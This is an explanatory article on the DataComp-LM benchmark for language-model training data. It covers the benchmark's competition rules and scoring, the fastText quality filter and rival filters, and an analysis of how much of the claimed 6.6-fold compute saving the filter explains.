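# DataComp-LM (DCLM): the data-curation benchmark and the training compute saved by classifier filtering

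## How the benchmark compares training datasets

DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a benchmark for comparing the text used to train language models. Unlike most machine-learning benchmarks, which fix only the test, it also fixes the model and the training procedure, so researchers compete only on their choice of text. Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DataComp-LM*, presented at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They built a dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with a simple filter that keeps a tenth of the web documents given to it. In the paper's best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on that dataset came close to the performance of Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute.

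### Pretraining and its cost

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Most of the text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw pages contain menus, advertisements and spam, and many are copies of one another. Developers therefore curate the data by extracting the readable text from each page, applying rules that discard obvious junk, removing duplicates, and often running a further filter that estimates quality.

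Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that a training run uses. A standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which adds four. For a model of 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion, or about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

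Better text lets a model reach a given score with less training compute. The compute multiplier is how many times more compute a model needs to reach that score with the old data than with the new data. If a model trained on the old data needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs to match one trained on the new data with 10²¹ FLOPs, the multiplier is 3. The multiplier is specific to a test and a score, so the same two datasets can give a different multiplier on another test.

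### The problem with earlier comparisons

Before DCLM, a group with a new dataset would typically train its own model on it and compare the scores with those of other published models. Those models differed in architecture, in settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), and in compute, any of which could explain a higher score. A 7B model trained on two trillion tokens will normally beat one trained on 300 billion, even if its text is somewhat worse. Many developers also disclosed little about their training data. As a result, Li and colleagues argued, it was unclear what a state-of-the-art training set should contain.

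DataComp-LM compares training datasets through a controlled experiment run as a competition. The paper reports 416 baseline experiments across different datasets and scales, which fill much of the first leaderboard.

### The competition, step by step

A participant first picks one of five scales, each labeled with the size of the model and the amount of training text. "1x" means about 20 tokens per parameter, and "2x" means twice that. The 1x ratio is close to the one that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed compute budget.

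| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | H100 hours | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
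| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

An H100 hour is one hour on one of Nvidia's H100 chips. The smallest run takes a single chip a little over a day, which puts it within reach of a university group. The largest would occupy sixteen chips for nearly three weeks. (Early versions of the paper had a 1B-5x scale in the middle row; version 4, of April 2025, has 3B-1x.)

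Participants then build a dataset, usually from DCLM-Pool, an unfiltered corpus of 240 trillion tokens that the team extracted from Common Crawl pages from 2013 to 2022. In the filtering track, participants may use only documents from the random subset of DCLM-Pool assigned to their scale. In the mixing track, they may add text from other sources, such as Wikipedia or their own crawl, and decide how much of each source to include.

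The filtering track caps the size of the pool at each scale. Without this cap, the small scales would be nearly useless as guides to the large ones. A 400M-1x run needs 8.2 billion tokens, and a participant who could draw them from the 15.7-trillion-token pool of the largest scale might keep only the best 0.05%. The same filter applied to all of DCLM-Pool would yield about 125 billion tokens, too few for even one 7B-1x run without repetition. The organisers wanted methods that could also supply much larger models, so they made the pool at every scale about 57 times the number of training tokens.

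Filters may use models trained on outside data. A ban would have excluded most of the filters worth testing, including the winning one, which was trained on examples of good writing from outside the pool. Participants may not bring in outside text, even indirectly, for instance with a "paraphrasing" model that replaces pool documents with passages it has memorised. They may use the test questions only for evaluation and for finding and removing leaked copies. The organisers did not remove such copies from DCLM-Pool in advance, but they supplied tools for detecting them and asked participants to report on contamination.

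Participants make no choices in the third step. The organisers' script splits the chosen text into tokens and shuffles it. A fixed recipe in OpenLM, an open-source training library, then trains a transformer, the standard design for language models. Participants may not change the training or evaluation code.

### How the scores work

The benchmark then evaluates the trained model on 53 tasks, with either no worked examples in the prompt or a few. Li and colleagues report three main scores. The first is accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice exam in 57 subjects ranging from school mathematics to law, on which guessing scores 25%. The second, CORE, is an average over 22 tasks chosen because they give a fairly steady signal even for small models. The third, EXTENDED, is the average over all 53 tasks.

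Raw accuracies do not average well, because guessing earns 50% on a two-choice test and almost nothing on an open question. CORE and EXTENDED therefore rescale each task before averaging:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The rescaled score, multiplied by 100, is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result. A model that answers 70% of a four-choice test correctly gets (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, or 60 points. The same accuracy on a two-choice test gives 40 points. The rescaling also magnifies differences, so one point of raw accuracy becomes 1.33 points on a four-choice task and 2 points on a two-choice task. A gap in CORE is therefore not directly comparable with a gap in MMLU, which the paper reports as plain accuracy.

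### Does a cheap ranking hold at larger scale?

The benchmark's design depends on the assumption that if dataset A beats dataset B in a small, standardised run, A will also win in the larger and differently built run that a developer cares about. Otherwise, small-scale results would favour the wrong datasets.

Li and colleagues tested whether small-scale results predict larger-scale ones by training models on ten curation methods at several scales. In version 4 of the paper, the Pearson correlation with the 7B-1x results, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.838 for the 400M-1x models, 0.956 for 1B-1x and 0.982 for 3B-1x. A participant cares more about how often the smaller run picks the better of two datasets. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in the same order at both scales is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.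 This is about 82% of pairs for the 400M models, 90% for 1B and 94% for 3B, compared with 50% by chance. The 3B run uses a fifth as many chip hours as 7B-1x, and the 400M run uses less than a hundredth.

An independent experiment produced a similar figure. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 corpora that differed in source, filtering and removal of duplicates. They used three random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run, such as the model's starting values. Ranking the corpora by the results of models at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, put about 80% of pairs in the same order as at 1 billion, leaving about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order.

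Which pairs of datasets are ranked in the wrong order matters more than how many. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which draws on the same 25 corpora, starts from the hypothesis that rankings are more likely to flip when scores are close together or the test is noisy. The ten methods in DCLM's check vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. At 400M, it is easy to tell a good filter from no filter but harder to choose between two good filters, which is the decision a serious entrant faces. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only ten points. By the usual approximation, 0.838 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.96.

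Part of the noise comes from the tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that benchmark accuracy at small scale is often noisy or no better than chance, and that how well a model predicts generic text is a poor guide to its performance on tasks. On MMLU, for example, a small model scores about 25% whatever its training text, so the score is no use for choosing between datasets. CORE avoids some of this problem through its selection of tasks. Magnusson and colleagues addressed it by measuring the probability that a model gives to the right answer, not only whether it picks that answer. With such measures, experiments using 0.01% of the target compute correctly predicted more than 80% of the pairwise comparisons between datasets at 1 billion parameters, on tests including MMLU.

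A developer's run may differ from the benchmark's in more than size, and the benchmark's fixed recipe might happen to favor one dataset over another that would do better under other settings. Li and colleagues therefore trained 1B-1x models under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing large). The datasets ranked in the same order each time, although their scores changed. The team also tried two other architectures. One followed Google's Gemma models, which are transformers with somewhat different components. The other was Mamba, which replaces the transformer's attention mechanism, the part that compares each token with earlier ones, with a running summary of the text so far. Better datasets still scored higher with both. The Mamba result is the stronger evidence because that design has much less in common with the standard recipe.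 However, these checks covered few datasets, and they are better evidence about large differences in quality than about small ones.

### What the checks leave untested

The correlations describe transfer only up to 7B parameters, the largest model size in the paper, and 138 billion training tokens. The 7B model that made DCLM well known was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, about 19 times as many, and commercial models are trained on even more.

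The benchmark largely avoids the need to repeat data because it supplies 57 pool tokens for every training token. A method can discard 98% of the text and still have enough for a single pass. The full DCLM-Baseline pipeline is close to that limit, since it reduced 240 trillion tokens to about 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. A developer with a much larger compute budget cannot count on the web supplying a proportionally larger pool. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) expect the limited volume of heavily filtered data to become a practical constraint as compute budgets rise. A ranking made where fresh text is plentiful may not hold for longer runs, where a stricter filter requires training on the same documents many times.

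Two training runs on the same dataset with different random seeds end with slightly different scores, and readers need to know the size of that difference before trusting a narrow win. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore this variation. Most entries in their comparisons come from a single training run and have no error bar for the seed.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives a rough estimate of this noise, though on a different set of tests. It includes models trained on random samples of DCLM text with three seeds each. The standard deviation of their average score was 0.56 percentage points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.03 at 3.33 billion. The second figure is probably too low, because three runs can score similarly by chance. The choice of documents also adds noise. On FineWeb-Edu, a rival dataset of educational web pages, drawing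 a different random sample moved the 3.33-billion-parameter results by 0.45 points, five times the effect of the training seed.

If two single runs each had a seed standard deviation of 0.56 points, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and a gap of less than 1.6 points could easily be chance. That threshold does not apply directly to CORE, whose tasks and rescaling differ, but it is a reason to put little weight on a lead of a point or less between two filters at the 1B-1x scale.

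## How the fastText filter works and how it compared with other filters

Li and colleagues made DCLM-Baseline by filtering all of DCLM-Pool in three stages. The first stage keeps only English pages, rejects some web addresses and applies rules on features such as page length and repetition. It leaves 199 of every 1,000 raw documents. Removing duplicates reduces these to 137, and the fastText classifier keeps 14 of those, or about one in ten.

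### The steps before the classifier

Before filtering, software has to extract the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but they include menus and copyright notices and are on average about twice as long as the output of resiliparse, the extractor the team chose. In the 1B-1x tests in *DataComp-LM*, resiliparse gave a CORE score of 24.1, compared with 20.7 for Common Crawl's text with the same cleaning rules. Another extractor, trafilatura, scored 24.5 but was about eight times slower. Using resiliparse instead of Common Crawl's text added 3.4 points, slightly more than the 2.7 points the classifier added in a separate test at the same scale.

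The cleaning rules come from RefinedWeb, a 2023 web dataset that beat three other open datasets in the team's first comparison. To remove duplicates, the team used a Bloom filter, which keeps a compact record of the word sequences that have already appeared. The filter drops a paragraph, or a whole document, if more than 80% of its 13-token sequences are already in the record. In an early 1B-1x test, this kind of filter raised CORE from 24.7 to 26.8.

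Many copies remain in DCLM-Baseline because Li and colleagues split the corpus into 100 parts and removed duplicates from each part separately. When they ran a different method, MinHash, across the whole dataset, it marked 85% of the documents for removal as near-copies. They saw no sign that these copies hurt their models, but a 7B-1x run uses only about 4% of the dataset's tokens, so it includes fewer copies of any one page than a much longer run would.

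### How the classifier scores a document

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText as a fast alternative to the neural networks then used to classify text. It could be trained on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor.

The DCLM classifier splits a document into words and pairs of neighboring words. Each word and each pair has its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and the average of these vectors is the document vector, d. A linear layer then computes one score for the label "high quality" and one for the label "web crawl", by multiplying d by a separate set of weights for each label, w₁ and w₂. The difference between the two scores determines the probability of "high quality":

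s = (w₁ − w₂) · d

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Because d is an average and the linear layer only multiplies and adds, s is itself an average, with one fixed number for each word or pair in the document. Once training is over, the classifier amounts to a long table in which every word and pair has a positive or negative value. (To save memory, fastText assigns word pairs to a limited number of slots, so unrelated pairs sometimes share a vector.)

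For example, the invented sentence "The sky looks blue because air scatters blue light more than red light" has 13 words and 12 pairs of neighboring words, so the filter looks up 25 values and averages them. If the average is 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A shopping page full of phrases such as "free shipping" might average −3, which gives a probability of 0.05.

Swapping two colors makes the sentence false: "The sky looks blue because air scatters red light more than blue light." It still has the same 13 words and ten of the same 12 word pairs, so its score will usually be almost the same. The classifier measures only vocabulary and phrasing, so it cannot detect factual errors, faulty arguments or contradictions within a page.

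Li and colleagues trained the filter on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Half of the positives, or reference set, came from OpenHermes 2.5 (OH-2.5), a collection of mostly synthetic instructions and answers. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team joined each ELI5 question to its top-rated answer, and kept only questions with at least three comments and a top answer that scored at least 5.

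The negative examples were random documents from an earlier version of the RefinedWeb reproduction. They were ordinary web pages that had already passed the cleaning rules, and some were presumably good. The earlier version used trafilatura, which strips repeated page elements such as menus more aggressively. The team suspects this helped, since a classifier trained on messier pages might learn to recognize menus instead of the main text.

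Half the training examples were positive, a proportion unrelated to the share of good pages on the web, so the classifier's probability can't be read directly as the chance that a page is good. The team used it only to rank documents and kept the top 10%. They published the trained classifier through their mlfoundations account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and later researchers have tested it directly.

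Some of those tests showed problems with judging text by its phrasing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the extreme scores of a classifier trained on the same kinds of data and suggested that it had learned to rate news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as low quality. Larger classifiers can also be influenced by style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia could raise its score from a classifier meant to detect educational value.

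### The rival filters

Li and colleagues compared fastText with six alternatives at the 1B-1x scale. They applied each filter to the RefinedWeb reproduction, and the first row of the table gives the score for that dataset with no quality filter.

| Filter | What it favors | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| PageRank, top 20% | Pages on sites that many others link to | 26.1 | 12.9 |
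| SemDedup | One document from each group with similar meaning | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier on BGE features | Documents that a linear classifier rates highly from a transformer's summary of them | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| AskLLM | Documents that a chat model calls suitable for training | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Perplexity | Text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Text whose words are among a small model's likely choices | 29.2 | 14.7 |
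| fastText | Text that resembles OpenHermes and ELI5 more than ordinary web pages | 30.2 | 15.4 |

Filtering by PageRank, Google's measure of a site's importance, did not improve results. The team divided the documents into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each. These models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, while a model trained on a random sample from all the fifths scored 27.8. A mixture of prominent and obscure sites may be better than either alone, though differences this small could also be noise.

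AskLLM uses the most compute of any method in the table. The version that worked best gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, up to 1,024 tokens of each document and asked whether the text was suitable for training. The score was the probability of "yes". A model of this size needs about 14 billion operations to process a token, and about 27 billion documents in DCLM-Pool reached the classifier stage. At roughly 500 tokens each, scoring them with AskLLM would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly twice the compute of the team's 2.6-trillion-token training run. Scoring them with fastText takes a few hundred additions per word.

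The perplexity and top-k filters used a model of only 154 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. They scored within 1.2 points of fastText. Given the noise between training runs, fastText's lead over them is weak evidence of a real difference, while its 2.7-point lead over no filter is stronger evidence. The team also tried several versions of the fastText classifier, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. They put some effort into the other filters too, testing several models and prompts for AskLLM.

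### Reference set, keep rate and word pairs

At the 7B-1x scale, the team varied one feature of the fastText filter at a time. The "GPT-3-style mix" combines Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 (web pages linked from Reddit) and approximates the reference set OpenAI used for GPT-3.

| Reference set | Keep rate | Features | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OH-2.5 + ELI5 | 10% | Words and pairs | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
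| GPT-3-style mix | 10% | Words and pairs | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | Words and pairs | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | Words and pairs | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| OH-2.5 + ELI5 | 15% | Words and pairs | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| OH-2.5 + ELI5 | 20% | Words and pairs | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| OH-2.5 + ELI5 | 10% | Words only | 40.0 | 28.3 | 22.1 |

These runs used a lower learning rate than the team's later ones, so their scores can't be compared with later 7B-1x results. Most of the MMLU scores are also close to chance, so the CORE column is more informative.

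The choice of reference set mattered most. Replacing OpenHermes and ELI5 with the next best set lowered the CORE score by 3.5 points, and replacing them with the worst set lowered it by 6.3. Keeping 20% of documents instead of 10% lowered it by 2.3 points. Dropping word pairs lowered it by 1.0 but slightly raised the EXTENDED score. The team tested no keep rate below 10% in this comparison, so these results don't establish the best rate.

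Filtering with a classifier trained on any of the three conventional reference sets produced a lower score than the 38.3 reached with the same training settings on the cleaned web pages with no quality filter. Since GPT-3, developers had used such sets, drawn from Wikipedia and other text that people regard as well written, to train quality classifiers.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer part of an explanation. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives would give document x the score

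p(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + W(x))

where R(x) is the probability of the document under the reference set and W(x) its probability under the web data. Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the ratio R(x)/W(x). A document gets a high rank if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the web, even if it is not especially typical of the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with several reference sets, including OpenHermes plus ELI5. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. The models' predictions of the reference set itself improved only up to a point, then got worse when the filter became very strict. For some reference sets, a model trained on the filtered web pages did better than one trained on the reference documents. They conclude that the filter works mainly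 by removing the worst web text, and that the text it keeps need not resemble the reference set closely.

Noise removal cannot fully explain why the fastText filter works, because a Wikipedia classifier should also remove spam, yet it lowered CORE. The reference set also determines which kinds of ordinary text the filter removes along with the noise. In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, strict filtering lowered accuracy when the reference set was a collection of mathematical web pages, probably because the remaining text was too specialized. OpenHermes and ELI5 cover many topics in a plain, explanatory style, but they also resemble test questions in form, which is an objection to using them as the reference set.

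### Human judgments of quality

To check whether people agreed with the filters, Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge 499 random documents that remained after rule-based cleaning and the removal of duplicates. Three people labeled each document as good or bad for training a language model, and the majority decided. The annotators knew what kinds of tasks the models would be tested on. Their instructions included a recipe for noodles with mushrooms as an example of a good document and a radio network's listing for a 1980s rock show as an example of a bad one.

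The team then measured how often each filter scored a document that people had approved above one they had rejected, where chance is 50%. AskLLM agreed best with the annotators, at about 82%, but the 1B-1x model trained on its selection scored about 28.5 on CORE, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters scored above 31. The best and worst fastText filters agreed with people about equally, at around 73%, so the team could not have used human agreement to choose between them.

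Inconsistent labels may be part of the problem, since annotators agreed with one another only 71% of the time on average. But when the team repeated the analysis on the 281 of 499 documents that all three annotators labeled the same way, it again found no useful relation between a filter's agreement with the annotators and its CORE score. The team suggests that people who judge documents one by one may assemble a collection with too little variety. The study did not test that idea, and it compared only a small number of filters.

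### Adding Wikipedia, books and code

Many developers add sources such as Wikipedia and books to their web text. Li and colleagues tested this at 1B-1x by replacing a third of the training text with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange question sites. The mixture raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4, an older web dataset, and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb. It lowered CORE by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline, from 31.1 to 29.9.

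The extra sources had not gone through the classifier, so the team next ran it on four of them and added each separately to DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline alone scored 31.7. The score was 31.5 with scientific papers, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with code. None of the four improved the score, though the first two drops are too small to mean much.

Perhaps the added sources help a weak web dataset by supplying good text that it lacks, while the filtered web pages already contain enough of it. The result holds only for what CORE measures, though. None of its 22 tasks involves writing a program, so the benefit of adding code would hardly show. The team added code and mathematics to DCLM-Baseline for its large training run, to make the model more broadly useful.

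### Is fastText still the best choice?

The obvious successor to fastText is a classifier built on BERT, a small transformer that processes each word in the context of the others and so can use word order across a whole passage. The BGE classifier in the 2024 comparison was a weak test of this approach because the team trained only a linear layer on the transformer's fixed output.

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, ran a more direct test in 2025, described in *Fasttext vs BERT*. The project trained both classifiers on the same examples, with MMLU questions as positives and documents from the DCLM pool as negatives, and adjusted all of BERT's parameters. It then filtered web pages from FineWeb with each classifier and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the top 10% and top 20%. The best model was trained on BERT's top 20%. It predicted the text in Paloma, a collection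 from many sources, slightly better than the fastText model did, using about 0.015 fewer bits per byte to encode it.

That favors BERT, but the test measured only how well the models predicted text, and a filter that uses MMLU questions as positive examples would break DCLM's rules. The test also doesn't show whether BERT would win with OpenHermes and ELI5 as the reference set.

Newer comparisons of complete filters have mostly found similar benchmark scores. In *Luxical* (2025), Merrick, Fang and colleagues, including *DataComp-LM* joint first author Alex Fang, applied the published DCLM classifier and the BERT-like classifier behind FineWeb-Edu to the same 600 billion tokens, kept 10% with each, and trained 3-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy was similar, but the fastText pipeline processed 19.0 mebibytes of text per second, against 1.6 for the BERT-like one, even though only the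 BERT-like one used a graphics chip. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 51.37% with the OpenHermes and ELI5 fastText classifier and 51.28% with a BERT classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings. In both comparisons the classifiers differed in their training examples as well as their design, so one classifier's better design could have offset its worse examples.

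Filters with equal scores can still choose different pages. *KYS-Modernbert-Quality-Scorer*, the model card of a newer transformer-based scorer, reports pairwise correlations of only 0.41 to 0.45 among the rankings of that scorer, the DCLM classifier and the FineWeb-Edu classifier. This is a reason to combine classifiers. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, did so for their Nemotron-CC dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the highest-quality part of that dataset for 1 trillion tokens scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM data. They also had a language model rephrase some of the text and relied less on cleaning rules, so the classifiers account for only part of the gain.

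*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared DCLM's fastText classifier with a method that aims for variety instead of quality by picking documents unlike those already chosen. Each method kept 40% of the documents. On seven language tasks, 1.1-billion-parameter models scored 50.2% with the fastText selection and 48.9% with the diverse one. The model trained on the diverse selection predicted code better, which suggests that the fastText classifier discards too many pages about programming.

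Speed remains the main argument for fastText, but how much it matters depends on the developer's computing budget. For a Turkish dataset, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that BERT scored about 97 documents per second and fastText about 8,900. At those speeds, a single process would need nine years with BERT, or five weeks with fastText, to score the 27 billion documents that reached DCLM's classifier. A laboratory that can spread the work over hundreds of chips may find the slower speed acceptable, and Marin concluded from its own test that it had no real reason to keep using fastText.

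The Turkish project trained a fastText model to reproduce much of BERT's filtering with less compute. The training data was about 480,000 texts that BERT had labeled keep or discard, and the resulting model agreed with BERT on 94.4% of new documents. An earlier fastText model, trained on only about 6,000 documents rated from 0 to 5, had matched the ratings 54% of the time, compared with 71% for BERT. The two tasks differ in difficulty, but the result suggests that a shortage of labeled examples can limit fastText's accuracy as much as its simple design does. *MiniCPM4* (2025) likewise describes a pipeline that keeps fastText because it needs little compute, and improves the positive examples by adding textbooks and web pages that a language model had rated highly.

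Transformers have a clearer advantage across languages. A fastText table of English words is little use for scoring Turkish, but a multilingual transformer can represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways across languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) added classifiers to such a transformer and trained 1-billion-parameter models on English and 20 other languages. Filtering with an educational-quality classifier trained only on English still significantly beat using unfiltered data. Computing the transformer's representations takes a lot of compute, but developers can reuse them for many classifiers. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) puts this one-time computation at about 4,000 compute hours for 20 languages, similar to the 3,700 H100 hours of one 7B-1x training run. Marin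 has since moved in this direction. For an August 2026 data mix, Marin (2026) released a quality scorer that combines a small transformer with precomputed representations of each document.

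## How much compute was saved, and how much of it the filter explains

The 6.6-fold saving comes from comparing a DCLM model with one that Meta built separately, using different text and a different recipe. *DataComp-LM* includes two more comparisons of this kind. The same DCLM model outscored MAP-Neo, previously the best model with public training data, while using 40% less compute. A shorter DCLM run beat Meta's Llama 2 7B on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

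### The three headline comparisons

All three figures follow from C ≈ 6ND. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The DCLM model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. The ratio is (8 × 15) / (7 × 2.6) ≈ 6.6. Llama 2 7B and MAP-Neo are the same size as the DCLM models, so those comparisons depend only on token counts. Llama 2 7B used 2 / 0.28 ≈ 7 times as much compute as the DCLM model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens. The DCLM model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens used 2.6 / 4.5 ≈ 0.58 times as much compute as MAP-Neo, or about 40% less.

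| Model | Tokens | FLOPs | MMLU | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM 7B, long run | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 63.7 | 57.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 |
| MAP-Neo 7B | 4.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 57.1 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | undisclosed | unknown | 62.7 | 57.0 | 45.1 |
| DCLM 7B, short run | 0.28 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
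| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.8 | 49.2 | 34.1 |

The long-run DCLM model scores slightly below Llama 3 8B and well above MAP-Neo on all three measures. The short-run model leads Llama 2 by 5 points on MMLU but trails it by 0.3 on CORE and 2.3 on EXTENDED, so the sevenfold saving holds only for MMLU. Mistral 7B v0.3 scores almost the same as the long-run model, but its developer has not disclosed the token count, so no ratio can be calculated.

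The figures differ between versions of the paper. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings of *DataComp-LM* reports 63% on MMLU with 2 trillion training tokens and half of MAP-Neo's compute. Version 4 reports 64% with 2.6 trillion tokens and 40% less compute than MAP-Neo.

### What went into the 2.6-trillion-token run

For the long run, Li and colleagues combined DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens with StarCoder, a collection of computer code, and ProofPile2, a collection of mathematical text. They trained for 2 trillion tokens on the resulting 4.1-trillion-token dataset, so the run did not test DCLM-Baseline alone.

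The team then ran a cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls to almost zero. They changed the training text to 30% mathematics and 70% DCLM-Baseline, with a stricter filter that kept the top 7% of documents instead of the top 10%. They ran the cooldown twice from the same starting point, once for 200 billion tokens and once for 270 billion, and averaged the parameters of the two models with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. They then trained the averaged model on about 100 billion more tokens so that it could handle passages of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048. The total of 2.6 trillion tokens includes both cooldowns.

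MMLU was about 52% before the cooldown. The two cooled-down models scored 62.7% and 63.4%, the model made by averaging them scored 63.9%, and the final long-context model scored 63.7%. The cooldown added more than ten points, while averaging added half a point over the better of the two models. How much of the cooldown's gain came from the new text is unclear, because lowering the learning rate raises scores by itself. The short run, which finished with a low learning rate, scored 50.8% with about a seventh of the tokens the long run had seen before its cooldown. The team reports no cooldown on DCLM-Baseline alone, which would have separated the two effects.

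### Why 6.6 is not the filter's compute multiplier

A compute multiplier compares the compute needed to reach the same score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates how much compute various improvements are worth and sets out rules for doing this with pairs of existing models. The improved model must outperform one trained with more compute, so that the ratio of their compute is a lower bound on the gain. The two models should share an architecture and training method if possible, and a pair that differs by several improvements can't be used to measure just one of them.

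The Llama 3 comparison fails the first rule, since the model trained with less compute scores lower. Closing the 2.5-point gap on MMLU could take a good deal more compute, because gains are harder to get at this level. The MAP-Neo comparison passes the first rule, so 1.7 (4.5 / 2.6) is a fair lower bound for the combined effect of all the differences between the two models, of which the filter is only one.

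Another difficulty is that Meta did not train Llama 3 8B in the way that reaches a given score most cheaply. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a model's prediction error, L, roughly follows

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Adding tokens (D) shrinks only the last term. Once that term is small, the model's limited size (N) accounts for most of the error that training can still remove, and more text helps little. Llama 3 8B saw about 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with about 370 for the DCLM model and 20 for a 1x run. A larger model could probably have matched Llama 3 8B with less training compute, but it would have cost more to run afterwards. Developers often accept expensive training to get a small model. Part of the 6.6 therefore reflects Meta's choice of model size and would remain if both developers had used the same text.

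Meta also curated its own data, which it has not released. The ratio therefore compares two curated datasets and can't measure how much compute filtering saves over not filtering.

### Estimating the filter's share from DCLM's own runs

The cleanest evidence comes from four 7B-1x runs in which Li and colleagues switched the fastText filter on and off at two learning rates.

| Learning rate | fastText filter | CORE | MMLU |
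|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Off | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| 0.0003 | On | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| 0.001 | Off | 39.7 | 25.5 |
| 0.001 | On | 44.1 | 38.3 |

At the better learning rate, the filter raised CORE by 4.4 points. Doubling the training tokens on DCLM-Baseline from 0.14 to 0.28 trillion raised CORE by 4.8 points, from 44.1 to 48.9. The filter's gain was therefore equivalent to a little less than one doubling of compute, a multiplier of 2^(4.4/4.8), or about 1.9.

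This estimate is rough and does not come from the paper. Each score comes from a single run, and an error of one point in the filter's gain would change the multiplier to 1.6 or 2.2. The paper also lists slightly different scores for DCLM-Baseline elsewhere, 44.8 at 7B-1x and 48.7 at 7B-2x. With those scores, doubling the compute adds 3.9 points and the multiplier is 2.2.

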